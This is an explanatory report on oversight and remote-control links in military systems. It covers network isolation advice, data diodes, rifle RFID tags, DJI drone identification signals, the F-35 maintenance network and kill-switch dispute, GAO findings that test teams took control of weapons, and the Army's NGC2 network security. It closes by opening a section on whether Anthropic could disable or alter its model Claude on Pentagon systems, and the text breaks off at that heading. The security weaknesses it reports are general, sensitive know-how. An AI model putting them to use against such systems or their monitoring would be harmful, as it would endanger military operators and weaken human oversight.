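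Three months later, CISA joined Australia's cyber agency and others in publishing advice that gives isolation much more weight. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) calls physical isolation of vital systems "the most effective form of protection". The directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the developments making attackers more capable.

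The two sets of advice are compatible because the second treats isolation mainly as a state operators can switch on. They should build vital systems on separate equipment, connect them in normal times, and be ready to disconnect them in a crisis and keep working. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a paper for the training company SANS, similarly describes isolation as a "control objective rather than a fixed condition".

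The Australian agency and its partners illustrate this with an imaginary electricity company that disconnects in five steps:

1. It stops employees elsewhere from reaching the control systems.
2. It stops remote access from inside its own buildings.
3. It cuts all links between office computers and control systems.
4. It cuts the less important links to other control systems.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

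The company would decide in advance what should trigger each step. It would also test isolating all its vital systems together, because testing one at a time might miss something that several of them need. A control system may depend on an office server for something as simple as the correct time. Once the systems are isolated, staff have to keep checking that nobody has reconnected them, by accident or on purpose.

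The agencies acknowledge that isolation has drawbacks, including missed security fixes and more reliance on disks and USB drives. They warn that the machines that check those drives for malicious code may also be missing updates.

Operators may also have to disconnect after an intruder is already inside the network. CISA's wider program tells them to assume that attackers may already have access and that telephone lines, the internet and suppliers may be unreliable, according to *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Disconnecting can stop the intruder from receiving outside instructions, but it does not remove code already in place.

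This approach suits a power company better than a nuclear force. A power company can send staff to operate equipment by hand, and its customers mainly need the electricity to keep flowing. A government needs its oversight links most during a crisis, which is when the plan calls for cutting them. It could safely cut a link used for routine maintenance, but if it cut the link that lets a president stop an operation, the president would lose that control.

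Weapons are also spread over large areas. The agencies accept that operators with many distant sites may need to use a telecommunications company's lines, which means they cannot physically isolate their networks. They recommend strong encryption on separate devices and treating the carrier's network as potentially hostile. Encryption protects the content of messages, but the operator still loses contact if the line fails.

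In a Lawfare podcast, Andy Grotto and Jim Dempsey discuss the "myth of the air gap" and US military bases' dependence on infrastructure inside and outside the fence. A base that disconnected every computer could still lose power because of an attack on a civilian utility.

### One-way links

A one-way link, or data diode, lets an owner watch a protected system without opening a way into it. In a typical design, a light source on the protected side sends data through a fiber to a light sensor on the outside, and there is no equipment for sending anything back. A firewall, by contrast, controls traffic with rules that someone can change or get wrong.

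Nuclear power plants are a good example, because engineers and regulators want to monitor a reactor from outside without letting an intruder operate it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance describes a plant network arranged in levels, with safety systems in the most protected level and data flowing only outward from it. The worm that struck an Ohio plant in 2003 could not have entered through such a one-way link, although it could still have arrived by another route.

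One-way links can be awkward to install because computers often confirm a connection by exchanging short messages, and a data diode blocks the replies. The Australian agency and its partners warn that a badly installed diode can disrupt the equipment it is meant to protect, and they tell operators to get expert advice. They also discuss cross domain solutions, which control how information moves between networks with different security levels. These can allow more kinds of exchange than a data diode, but where data can travel inward, the owner again has to trust the equipment that checks it.

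A single one-way link cannot protect both a network's secrets and the control of its computers. An outward link blocks incoming commands but lets information leave, so it would not have stopped the theft of South Korea's war plans. An inward link could have delivered antivirus updates while giving the stolen files no way out through the same connection, but a malicious update could still have come in and damaged the computers.

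An outward link also does not let an overseer act. During the 2010 Minuteman failure, such a link could have shown the crews that their missiles were safe, but the crews would have needed a separate command link to stop a launch.

A one-way link also does not guarantee that the data is true. It delivers whatever the protected side sends, including readings from a broken sensor or one altered by a dishonest technician. The overseer cannot use the link to request another reading. A second, independent sensor would help, as it does in early warning. Otherwise, someone has to inspect the equipment in person.

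## Rifle tags, drone identification signals and the F-35 maintenance network

Conventional weapons and equipment also have oversight links, often for everyday purposes such as counting rifles or ordering spare parts. Radio tags on US military rifles and the identification signals of DJI drones only reveal information, but an enemy could use it to find and kill soldiers. The network that manages maintenance for the F-35 fighter also reveals information, and it can affect whether a jet flies. A proposed kill switch for exported weapons would be designed to stop them from working. None of these cases involved AI.

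### Radio tags on military firearms

At least 1,900 US military firearms were lost or stolen during the 2010s, and some were later used in violent crimes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why are US military weapons going missing?* The count later rose to at least 2,000, according to Federal News Network's *Congress plans fixes for US military’s AWOL weapons problems*. The House Oversight Committee (2021), in a letter to the Pentagon, mentioned a pistol, reportedly the Army's, linked to four shootings in Albany, New York.

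The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the military could account for 99.999% of its firearms, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military. But 1,900 losses in ten years is an average of 190 a year. For 190 guns to be only 0.001% of the total, the military would need 19 million guns, or about nine for every active and reserve service member. The spokesman's figure may exclude lost guns that were later found.

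The U.S. Air Force became more interested in tagging its guns after a machine gun disappeared in 2018 from a unit guarding a nuclear missile base. The authorities recovered the gun. The tags are small radio chips like those shops use to deter theft. According to the Air Force, a tag has no power source of its own and uses the energy of a reader's radio signal to send back an identifying number.

This makes counting much faster, because an armorer can scan a whole rack of rifles without handling each one. A full count at a US base in England fell from four days to 45 minutes, according to *100th LRS Airmen integrate new RFID Tracking System* (Villagomez, 2023). The article gives a smaller overall saving of 75%, presumably because the tags do not speed up every part of the work.

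In September 2021, the Associated Press reported that rifle tags could let an enemy detect troops. Companies that install the tags said a scanner had to be within a few dozen feet to read them. Two security experts tested this for the news agency in a California field, using about $500 of equipment. They detected a tag inside a rifle from 210 feet away while keeping to US limits on transmission power. They thought an enemy who ignored those limits could detect one from miles away.

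In *The Truth About Tracking Military Weapons via RFID* (2021), a reply in the trade publication RFID Journal, founder Mark Roberti called a detection range of miles "highly unlikely, if not impossible". He pointed out that a tag responds only when a reader signals to it. An enemy searching for tags would therefore have to broadcast a signal, which US forces could detect from much farther away than the enemy could detect a tag.

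The physics gives Roberti some support. A radio signal spreads out as it travels, so a reader with the same antenna needs four times the power to energize a tag at twice the distance. One mile is about 25 times as far as 210 feet, so it would take

(5,280 / 210)² ≈ 630

times the power, and the reader would still have to pick up a much fainter reply. Anyone transmitting that strongly would be easy to find.

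His case is weaker at short range. He notes that an M16 rifle is effective at 1,800 feet, so soldiers could shoot enemies long before they got close enough to read a tag. That assumes the soldiers can identify the enemy, which is often hard in a town. An enemy also loses little if soldiers find and destroy a $500 reader.

The experts also showed that a copied tag could make the inventory show a rifle that was no longer there. Roberti replied that the military could catch such copies by checking a second number built into the chip, although this would slow down the count. The tags save a lot of time, but executives at two companies that had installed them agreed that a corrupt insider could fool the system, and one executive said it was "not truly an anti-theft system".

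The services came to different decisions, and the Pentagon's own policy staff appeared not to know that any of them were tagging guns.

| Organization | Position on tagged firearms in autumn 2021 |
|---|---|
| Marine Corps | Rejected them because they make Marines easier to detect |
| Navy | Had used them in one armory, but said it would stop |
| Air Force | Let unit commanders decide; at least five bases had used them |
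| Army | Let unit commanders decide; one Green Beret unit used them in "a few" arms rooms |
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Opposed them except in limited cases, such as guns used only at a firing range |

The Pentagon first told the Associated Press that the security risk had kept the services from tagging guns. When reporters said they had found units that were tagging them, the Pentagon replied that it tried to balance bans against the freedom to adopt new technology. The Pentagon's exception for firing ranges is sensible, because a tag can reveal a soldier's position only if the soldier carries the gun somewhere an enemy might be. But the Green Berets could take their tagged weapons into the field.

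The House Oversight Committee asked for a briefing on how widely the services used the tags and what risks they posed. The Air Force kept using them. The base in England announced its system in 2023, and a supervisor there said it showed when weapons "are deployed out", which suggests that some tagged guns leave the base. *Innovative RFID technology enhances inventory management at 52nd LRS*, an undated Air Force article by Sanchez-Chen, quotes a sergeant as saying that several Defense Department agencies already used such tags to account for weapons.

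### The identification signal of DJI drones

A rifle tag responds only when a reader signals to it, but many drones made by the Chinese company DJI continually broadcast their identity and location. In October 2017, DJI introduced AeroScope, a receiver that lets police, security agencies and aviation authorities identify drones in flight (DJI, 2017). If someone flies a drone near an airport runway, the police can find the pilot as well as the drone.

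AeroScope can pick up the signal from about 30 miles away, according to Mezha.Media (2023), a Ukrainian technology site. That is roughly 750 times the distance at which the experts in California read the rifle tag. Roberti's point about the enemy giving away his own position does not apply either, because an AeroScope receiver does not need to transmit.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, both armies used DJI drones. That March, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Russian forces were using AeroScope to find Ukrainian drone operators and attack them, as Fortune (2022) reported. Ukrainians also accused DJI of deliberately impairing Ukraine's AeroScope receivers. DJI denied this and suggested that the faulty units might have gone too long without power or an internet connection.

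DJI stopped selling drones to Russia and Ukraine in April, but this did not affect drones already in use. PetaPixel's *Ukrainians Say Russia is Still Tracking Their Drones with DJI AeroScope* (2022) quotes a Ukrainian pilot who saw no change in May. The public evidence that Russia used AeroScope to target operators comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and pilots, who were well placed to see the attacks but less able to prove how Russia had found a particular pilot.

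DJI had said that the signal was encrypted, which would have let only authorized users read it. The security researcher Kevin Finisterre showed in March 2022 that the signal was unencrypted, according to DroneXL (2022), and DJI withdrew the claim.

*Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, an academic study by Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues (2023), confirmed his finding the following year. The researchers examined several DJI models and found that anyone with inexpensive, widely available equipment could read the position of both the drone and its pilot. Ruhr University Bochum, where several of them worked, quotes Schiller as saying that "practically anyone" could do this with relatively simple methods.

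They also found that a pilot could turn off the signal or make it report a false position. A smuggler has good reason to do this, while an ordinary hobbyist probably never thinks of it, so the signal may have been least reliable for the pilots the police most wanted to find.

The identification signal cannot bring down a drone. Separately, Schiller and colleagues found 16 security flaws in DJI devices, some of which could have let an attacker crash a drone in flight. DJI had fixed them by the time Ruhr University Bochum (2023) announced the study.

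Encrypting the signal would have stopped people without an authorized receiver from reading it, but it might not have protected the Ukrainian operators. Fedorov complained that Russian forces had AeroScope, the receiver DJI had built for authorized users. DJI had designed the system for police to use against reckless pilots, but in a war both armies can have the receivers.

DJI had discontinued AeroScope by March 2023, which made official receivers harder to buy, but its drones kept broadcasting a signal that other equipment could read. DJI could have hidden the drones' operators only by letting them switch the signal off, which would have defeated the signal's public-safety purpose.

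### The F-35's logistics system

The F-35's maintenance network affects the aircraft more directly, because crews rely on it to decide whether a jet is fit to fly. The original network, the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), combined maintenance histories, spare parts orders, flight planning and training records. In 2020 the Pentagon announced a successor, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), and has been introducing it in stages.

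Gathering the data in one place lets the manufacturer notice patterns that no air force would see alone. If the same pump fails early on two jets in Norway and three in Japan, the manufacturer can spot the problem and order replacements before more pumps fail.

It also creates a single point of failure. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, warned that data from the whole US fleet passed through one central entry point and one main operating unit, neither of which had a backup. If either failed, the entire fleet could go offline. After tests in 2018, Pentagon testers reported that ALIS still had some of the cybersecurity weaknesses found in earlier tests.

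The system could also ground a jet without any intruder. GAO found in 2020 that electronic records for parts were often wrong, corrupted or missing. ALIS would then indicate that a jet should not fly even though mechanics knew the part was sound. Squadron leaders sometimes flew the jet anyway, accepting the risk themselves.

An intruder who altered such records might ground a safe aircraft or, worse, put a dangerous one in the air. But the squadron leaders' decisions show that ALIS only advised people, who could inspect the part and overrule it. The danger would be greater if they had no other records to check ALIS against, or if false entries became so common that they stopped trusting the accurate ones.

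Partner countries objected mainly to how much the network revealed. In 2017 Norway's defense ministry said that the jets automatically sent data to the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, after each flight, and that countries needed a filter to withhold sensitive information. Maintenance data could show how often a country flies its jets and how many are ready for combat. Lockheed Martin won a contract in 2018 to build controls that let each country decide what to share.

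A country that uses such a filter to withhold data on a failed part makes it harder for the manufacturer to spot a fault that affects everyone. The filter controls what leaves the country's computers, but the country still depends on parts and software from abroad.

### The dispute over an F-35 kill switch

In March 2025 this dependence led to a rumor that the United States could remotely switch off other countries' F-35s. The rumor spread after President Trump announced a halt to military aid and intelligence sharing for Ukraine, according to The Defense Post's *Pentagon Dismisses Claims of Remote ‘Kill Switch’ in Exported F-35s*. Canada faced calls to reconsider its order for 88 of the jets.

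On March 18, the Pentagon office that runs the F-35 program said, "There is no kill switch." *There Is No Kill Switch*, an article on the website of the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, traces the idea to an unsubstantiated rumor on social media. There is no public evidence that the jet has one.

Outsiders can't easily confirm the denial, however. Lockheed Martin and, to a lesser extent, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney have kept key rights to the aircraft's technical data, according to TWZ, a defense news site. A country that cannot examine all of the software has to take some of the assurance on trust, and trust was low that month. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that two American allies, Canada and Portugal, were publicly reconsidering which fighters to buy. Neither mentioned a kill switch when announcing this, according to Gizmodo.

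Gizmodo argued that the jet's software requirements "amount to the same thing" as a kill switch. TWZ wrote that nobody would need a kill switch to hobble exported F-35s. Both are right that the United States has a great deal of power over the aircraft, but a remote off switch and dependence on a supplier differ in how fast they work and who could use them.

A remote off switch would work immediately. If it existed, a country could lose all its jets on the first morning of a war, and an intruder who got control of the switch could have the same effect. A supplier that withholds parts has to wait for the old ones to wear out. Suppose that a country has 40 working jets and, without new parts, loses 5% of those still flying each month. After a year it would have

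40 × 0.95¹² ≈ 22

left. That is a serious loss, but it would leave time to fight a short war, find other suppliers or negotiate. A stockpile of parts would slow the decline, whereas it would be no help at all against an off switch.

Losing access to software updates can take even longer to matter. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found that the F-35 program delivered no new combat capability in fiscal year 2025, partly because the latest software was unstable. A country cut off that year would have missed any fixes to existing faults, but no new combat capability. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that Block 4, a major upgrade program, is at least five years late and more than $6 billion over its original estimates.

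In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program for buying a Russian air defense system. It never delivered the jets Turkey had ordered, and Turkish companies lost their place in the supply chain. This was a political decision that required no kill switch, and better network security would not have prevented it.

An intruder cannot use this kind of power as easily as a government can. Stopping engine parts for months would mean deceiving many people who would notice that the parts had not arrived. An intruder could more realistically disrupt the logistics network at a critical moment, which might ground jets for days while mechanics worked from paper records.

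### Zittrain's proposal for kill switches in exported weapons

In 2014 the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry* that exported weapons should have a real kill switch. That summer the insurgent group ISIS had captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including tanks and helicopters. ISIS then used these weapons to seize the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces.

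Zittrain compared the idea to the switch that lets the owner of a stolen iPhone disable it, and noted that iPhone thefts had fallen sharply after Apple introduced it. He suggested that any weapon with onboard electronics could have an expiration date, after which it would work only if it received a coded renewal signal from a satellite. The owner would renew the weapons routinely and stop if someone stole them. When Popular Science's *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?* asked how this could work on battlefields with few cell towers, he pointed out that drones already depend on communications with a base that may be thousands of miles away.

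Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. The country that bought the weapons could use it against thieves, as Iraq might have done in 2014. The country that sold them could keep it, which would turn weapons from a product into a service. Or the UN Security Council could hold it and use it only after a vote, although he expected China or Russia would usually veto such a resolution.

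Zittrain acknowledged that a kill switch might fail when its owner needed it. He worried more that it might work when it should not, for example because an enemy had hacked it. The security expert Schneier (2014) linked to the essay in *Kill Switches for Weapons*, and a reader responded with the same objection, warning that if an enemy found "one tiny error", a weapon could become useless in the right hands too. US commanders had rejected destruct links on nuclear missiles for much the same reason.

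Zittrain answered that designers could use well-tested methods of authentication, like those that protect the coded locks on nuclear weapons. Authentication makes signals harder to forge, but an enemy could still disarm the owner of expiring weapons by blocking the renewals for long enough. If a weapon instead has a switch that turns it off on command, blocking the signal keeps it working for whoever has it.

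A shorter renewal period disables captured weapons sooner. ISIS took Mosul on June 10, 2014, and the dam about eight weeks later. If the captured weapons had needed renewal every 30 days, they would have stopped working before the attack on the dam. With 90 days, some might have kept working through it. But a shorter period also lets an enemy disarm the rightful owner by blocking fewer renewals, perhaps during a siege, when the owner's soldiers most need their weapons.

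The owner also has to know which weapons to stop renewing. An army that has just fled a city may have poor records of which tanks it left behind and which its soldiers drove away. It could stop renewing all of them and disable some that its soldiers still have, or keep renewing those it was unsure about and leave the enemy with some that work.

Zittrain expected that many buyers would buy elsewhere if the seller kept the switch, though some would have no other source. He also worried that governments might sell more weapons because they believed they could turn them off later. If people then found an easy way around the switch, he wrote, "we would be worse off than before".

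## Security tests of US weapons and the Army's new command network

The Pentagon's own tests give some reason to doubt Zittrain's trust that designers would protect a kill switch with well-tested methods. From 2012 to 2017, its test teams found serious weaknesses in nearly every new weapon system they examined. The Pentagon has since tightened its rules, but in 2025 an Army official warned that a prototype battlefield network lacked basic controls, including any record of what its users did, so much of the danger in that case came from too little oversight.

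### What the testers found

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) was GAO's first study of how well the Pentagon protects weapons it is still developing. The auditors read reports of tests the military ran on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from the test organizations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine major weapons programs. They chose the nine programs to include every service, so the interviews are not a representative sample. To keep the study unclassified, they did not name the weapons or give details of their flaws.

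Nearly all the major programs that went through operational testing in those years had "mission-critical" weaknesses, roughly those that could keep a weapon from doing its job. One two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and fully controlled it within a day. Another team could see the operators' screens and manipulate the system. A third made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. The teams mostly used simple tools, and GAO attributed their success partly to basic failings such as poor password management and unencrypted communications.

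Some weapons did better. One kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could get physically near it, which would include someone touring a ship.

The testers also went largely unnoticed. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another escaped notice even though it was deliberately "noisy". Often the equipment had recorded the intrusion, but the operators had not looked at the records. One warning system correctly flagged the testers, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. When another team forced a system to restart, the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal.

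In these cases, the operators needed time and instructions to use the sensors they had, and more sensors would not have helped much. At least one system had no written procedure for reviewing its logs.

Programs did not always fix the weaknesses that testers found. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses from an earlier test, and the testers used the same ones to take control again. Officials said they had a solution but had not put it in place because of contractor error. Fixes can also be slow to install. Officials from another program said they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing one could take months. Testing matters because a bad update to an aircraft, unlike one to an email system, could be catastrophic.

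### The dispute over realism

Many program officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. They cited the security controls they had installed. But test teams had routinely defeated poorly implemented controls, so a list of controls is weak evidence that a system is secure.

Officials whose weapons had done badly in tests objected that the testers received more information and access than a real enemy would have. The test organizations and the NSA replied that a real enemy has more time and money, and that this head start lets testers imitate a more capable attacker in the time available.

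The testers have the stronger case. Most assessments lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The teams generally imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. One team was not allowed to attack the contractor's corporate network, which the weapon used, and another could not attack through classified networks. None of the tests GAO reviewed covered counterfeit parts. The testers therefore probably missed many weaknesses.

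Still, the objection has some force for weapons that few outsiders understand. Lindsay argued, about nuclear command, that much of the difficulty is learning how an unfamiliar system works, and testers who receive the design documents skip that step. The objection is weaker when testers can simply guess a password, which one team did in seconds.

The tests also covered weapons that were still in development, so programs could fix the weaknesses before troops received the weapons. Each example describes one weapon, not all of them. The examples show what a competent team could do to an unfinished weapon under test conditions, but not that an enemy could disable the same weapon in a war.

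### Changes since 2018

GAO traced the poor results to a late start. Until around 2014, the Pentagon had concentrated on protecting its networks and office systems and had paid little attention to weapons. The tests therefore mostly reflected older policies. Between 2014 and 2018, the department issued or updated at least 15 policies and guides on securing weapons.

GAO's follow-up study, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found that the programs it examined had done or planned more cybersecurity testing during development than earlier ones. But three of the five programs had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements, even though the Pentagon's own guidance warns, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it."

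GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps issue guidance on writing such requirements into contracts. The Army did so in March 2022, but the recommendations for the Navy and Marine Corps were still open in May 2026. Navy officials said that month that they expected to finish by the end of fiscal year 2028, more than seven years after GAO made the recommendations.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programs. It now tracks whether programs complete key cybersecurity assessments on time and whether they have a zero-trust strategy. GAO also found that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to more than 12 years.

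The 2018 findings are therefore out of date for any particular weapon, but designs from that period will be in use for a long time. GAO warned in 2018 that connecting older weapons to newer, better protected ones could put the newer ones at risk.

### The Army's prototype network

The Army is connecting much of its equipment through Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Soldiers carry tablets that show where friendly forces are, and artillery crews can receive fire missions digitally. Commanders can therefore use the same network to observe their forces and direct weapons.

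The Army's new command network replaces WIN-T, which the Army began fielding in 2004. Keeping WIN-T would not have been safe either. Fortune (2016) reported that Pentagon testers had found improvements in a later version but also continuing security weaknesses, which they considered a risk to the many systems connected to it.

Anduril, a company that makes drones and military software, won a $100 million contract to build a prototype of NGC2 with partners including the data analysis company Palantir. Anduril said the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

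On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, wrote an internal memo about the prototype's security. As the prototype's authorizing official, Chiulli was responsible for judging whether its cyber risk was acceptable. According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, Chiulli wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetected access.

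Chiulli's three reasons were that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Any authorized user could reach all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or duties, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that had not gone through the Army's security assessments. One of them had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment, some of which might have proved minor.

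Chiulli also criticized how the Army was managing the work. The memo described "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

### The replies

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process that helped the Army find and reduce weaknesses. Collins (2025) reported in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* that he said the process had let the Army quickly help the developer "put mitigations in place". Anduril said that it had already dealt with the concerns during normal development and that the memo reflected "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said, "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform."

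These replies do not contradict the memo. Garciga and Anduril said that the problems had been addressed and did not deny that they had existed. Palantir answered only for its own product, while Chiulli was judging the whole system, including other companies' applications.

The Army and the companies replied less than a month after the memo. A developer can add a log in that time, but properly reviewing hundreds of possible flaws may take longer. The published replies included no test results, so outsiders could not verify the fixes.

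There is some evidence that one fix was unfinished. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's senior staff officer for networks, told reporters that the Army was working on access rules based on attributes, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. Under such rules, the system compares labels on each piece of data with facts about the user, such as clearance and job. An artillery officer might see the targets assigned to her division but not the name of the spy who reported them. Rey described this as something the Army still wanted to achieve, but he was discussing the Army's data in general, so the prototype may already have had simpler controls.

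The memo also reflects well on the Army. In 2018, GAO met program officials who vouched for weapons that nobody had tested. Seven years later, an official formally responsible for the risk put a harsh judgment of the network in writing while it was still a prototype and comparatively cheap to fix.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December 2025 Congress was considering withholding half of NGC2's funding until it had enough proof that the system worked.

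### Missing oversight as a security failure

The prototype complicates the argument that more oversight means more risk. A link for watching or commanding a weapon does give an intruder something to attack, but the Army had already built these links so that its soldiers could share data and fire artillery. It had not built the means to oversee the people and software using them. An intruder with one soldier's login could have read everything on the network, and without a log the Army might never have found out.

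Leaving out the log did not make the network harder to enter. A log needs protection, because a thief could use it to learn who is working on what, and someone must have access to it. But that risk is small compared with being unable to detect an intruder. Checking an application before installing it adds even less risk, because a reviewer can do so on a separate computer without adding any connection to the battlefield.

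The simple argument still applies to the decision to connect something in the first place. If an artillery crew doesn't need a particular data feed, leaving it out removes one route for an intruder. But once the crew is connected, leaving out the monitoring removes most of the chance of catching an intruder and reduces exposure very little.

In the earlier weapons tests, several systems had logs or alarms that correctly recorded the intrusion, but nobody acted on them. A log would therefore have resolved Chiulli's complaint only if the Army had also assigned someone to read it.

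### A common data layer

On June 22, 2026, the Army announced a common data layer for NGC2, with Anduril in charge. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes the network as having four layers. Radios and satellites in the transport layer move information between users. The infrastructure layer stores and processes it, the data layer makes it available in a common form, and the application layer contains the tools soldiers use. If a drone spots a tank, for example, the data layer can supply the sighting to both a map and an artillery program.

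Until then, two divisions had been testing different data layers. Anduril had built one from scratch for the 4th Infantry Division. Lockheed Martin's version for the 25th Infantry Division started from an improved version of an existing network (Pomerleau, 2026, *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*). DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reported that Anduril's Lattice software will now be the backbone for both divisions and that Lockheed Martin will help install it. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) adds that Palantir remains a partner and that the 4th Infantry Division had practiced fighting through cyber and electronic attacks in May.

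In July about 10,000 soldiers from the division took the network into the Mojave Desert for a ten-day exercise. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that they liked seeing each other's locations in real time, but that hardware overheated and connections failed fairly often. Soldiers cooled some antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

The Army nevertheless declared the network ready to expand. In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk to national security than moving too fast. Chiulli had complained of a rush ten months earlier. A slow program does leave soldiers with the older network, which has its own weaknesses, but that is a better argument for quick security reviews than for skipping them.

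### Security work reported in August 2026

By August the Army was describing a much stricter process. The official in charge of the program told Axios, for its article *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the network. Security teams keep scanning the software afterwards. Army Cyber Command had assessed the network's defenses during the past year of testing. The Army also said it had turned away vendors that could not meet its requirements.

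Monitoring tools had also detected unusual behavior in one application during a recent test and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it. The Army did not tell Axios what they found, so the incident may have been a false alarm. Either way, the Army could now detect and isolate something it might have missed in September 2025.

| Problem in Chiulli's memo | Later measure | What remains uncertain |
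|---|---|---|
| The Army could not control who saw what | Labels on data and access rules based on the user's attributes, which the Army was working on in October 2025 | How much of the network enforces these rules |
| It could not see what users were doing | Tools that monitor applications and quarantine suspicious ones | Whether they watch people as closely as software |
| It could not verify the software | Scans and reviews before and after installation | How many flaws the reviews miss |

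The public evidence is strongest for the Army's checks on software and weakest for its monitoring of users. An intruder with a stolen login might use only approved applications, in which case scanning them for flaws would not reveal him. The Army may well monitor its users too, but the quarantine is not evidence that it does.

These accounts all come from officials responsible for the network. They are more specific than the 2025 replies, and the quarantine actually happened, but independent test results would be better evidence.

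Automatic quarantine could also wrongly isolate an artillery program when a crew needs it in combat, and an enemy might try to provoke that mistake. The Army has to decide how much suspicious behavior to tolerate from a program that soldiers are using under fire.

### Easier monitoring and a more serious compromise

A common data layer probably makes activity easier to monitor. NGC2 has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. If 40 applications all exchanged data directly with one another, the Army would have 780 connections to watch, compared with 40 if they exchanged data only through the data layer. Not every application would need to exchange data with every other, so 780 is an upper limit, but the Army would still have fewer connections to check. It could also apply the same access rules to all of them and keep one set of logs in one format.

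The same arrangement makes a compromise of the data layer more serious. Suppose an intruder changes the recorded position of a friendly unit. If the false position is only in one artillery program, someone may notice that it disagrees with the map. If it is in the data layer, the map and the artillery program could show the same wrong position, because the two programs are not independent, unlike the two kinds of sensor used for early warning.

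A common data layer could make the network safer or more vulnerable, depending on how far an intruder gets. Good access rules limit the damage from one stolen login to what that soldier is allowed to see and do. In this respect, a well-run common layer could be safer than the prototype, which let any user see everything. Access rules help much less against an intruder who takes over the layer that enforces them. That intruder might also be able to erase the logs, unless the Army keeps copies somewhere the data layer cannot change them.

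Separate systems can also be vulnerable, because military systems were already connected to one another when GAO studied them in 2018, and an attacker who reached one could sometimes reach others. Still, while the two divisions used different data layers, a flaw in one might not have existed in the other. The Army now has one design to inspect and repair, but a flaw in it could affect every unit that uses it. The F-35's maintenance network involved a similar tradeoff, since it gathered useful data in one place but could also fail there.

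Some soldiers in the Mojave kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. A whiteboard is slow and soon out of date, but an intruder in the network cannot alter it, so a crew can compare it with the screen.

Anduril argues that a common layer keeps any one company from controlling too much, because the Army can add a new sensor or application without rebuilding everything underneath. This is persuasive for applications. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million in October 2026 to build them. The data layer itself is presumably much harder to replace, since every application relies on it. It accounted for only $140 million, or about 4%, of the roughly $3.3 billion the Army requested for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, so its cost understates its importance for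 security.

The Army is already extending the network. III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the transport and infrastructure layers in September 2026 and was the first unit to replace WIN-T with them under a new process that combines delivery and training (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). I Corps, which would fight in the Pacific, is due to get all four layers. Its data layer comes under a new contract with Anduril worth up to $1.8 billion over five years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

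The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, although GAO found that it had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the total cost. In their report on a test in early 2026, the Army's evaluators left it to later tests to review the system's vulnerabilities and its ability to survive new threats. The Army would have far fewer units to protect if that review found a serious flaw in the data layer now rather than in 2032.

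## Who can change or switch off an AI model on a military network

When a military runs an AI model on its networks, the company that trained the model may keep some control over it. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, formally labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, arguing that the company might disable or alter its AI model, Claude, during a military operation. According to court records, Anthropic could not reach Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. But Anthropic still trained each new version, and the government's case came to depend on that. OpenAI, a rival developer, published terms for classified work that give it a larger continuing role.

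### How the dispute began

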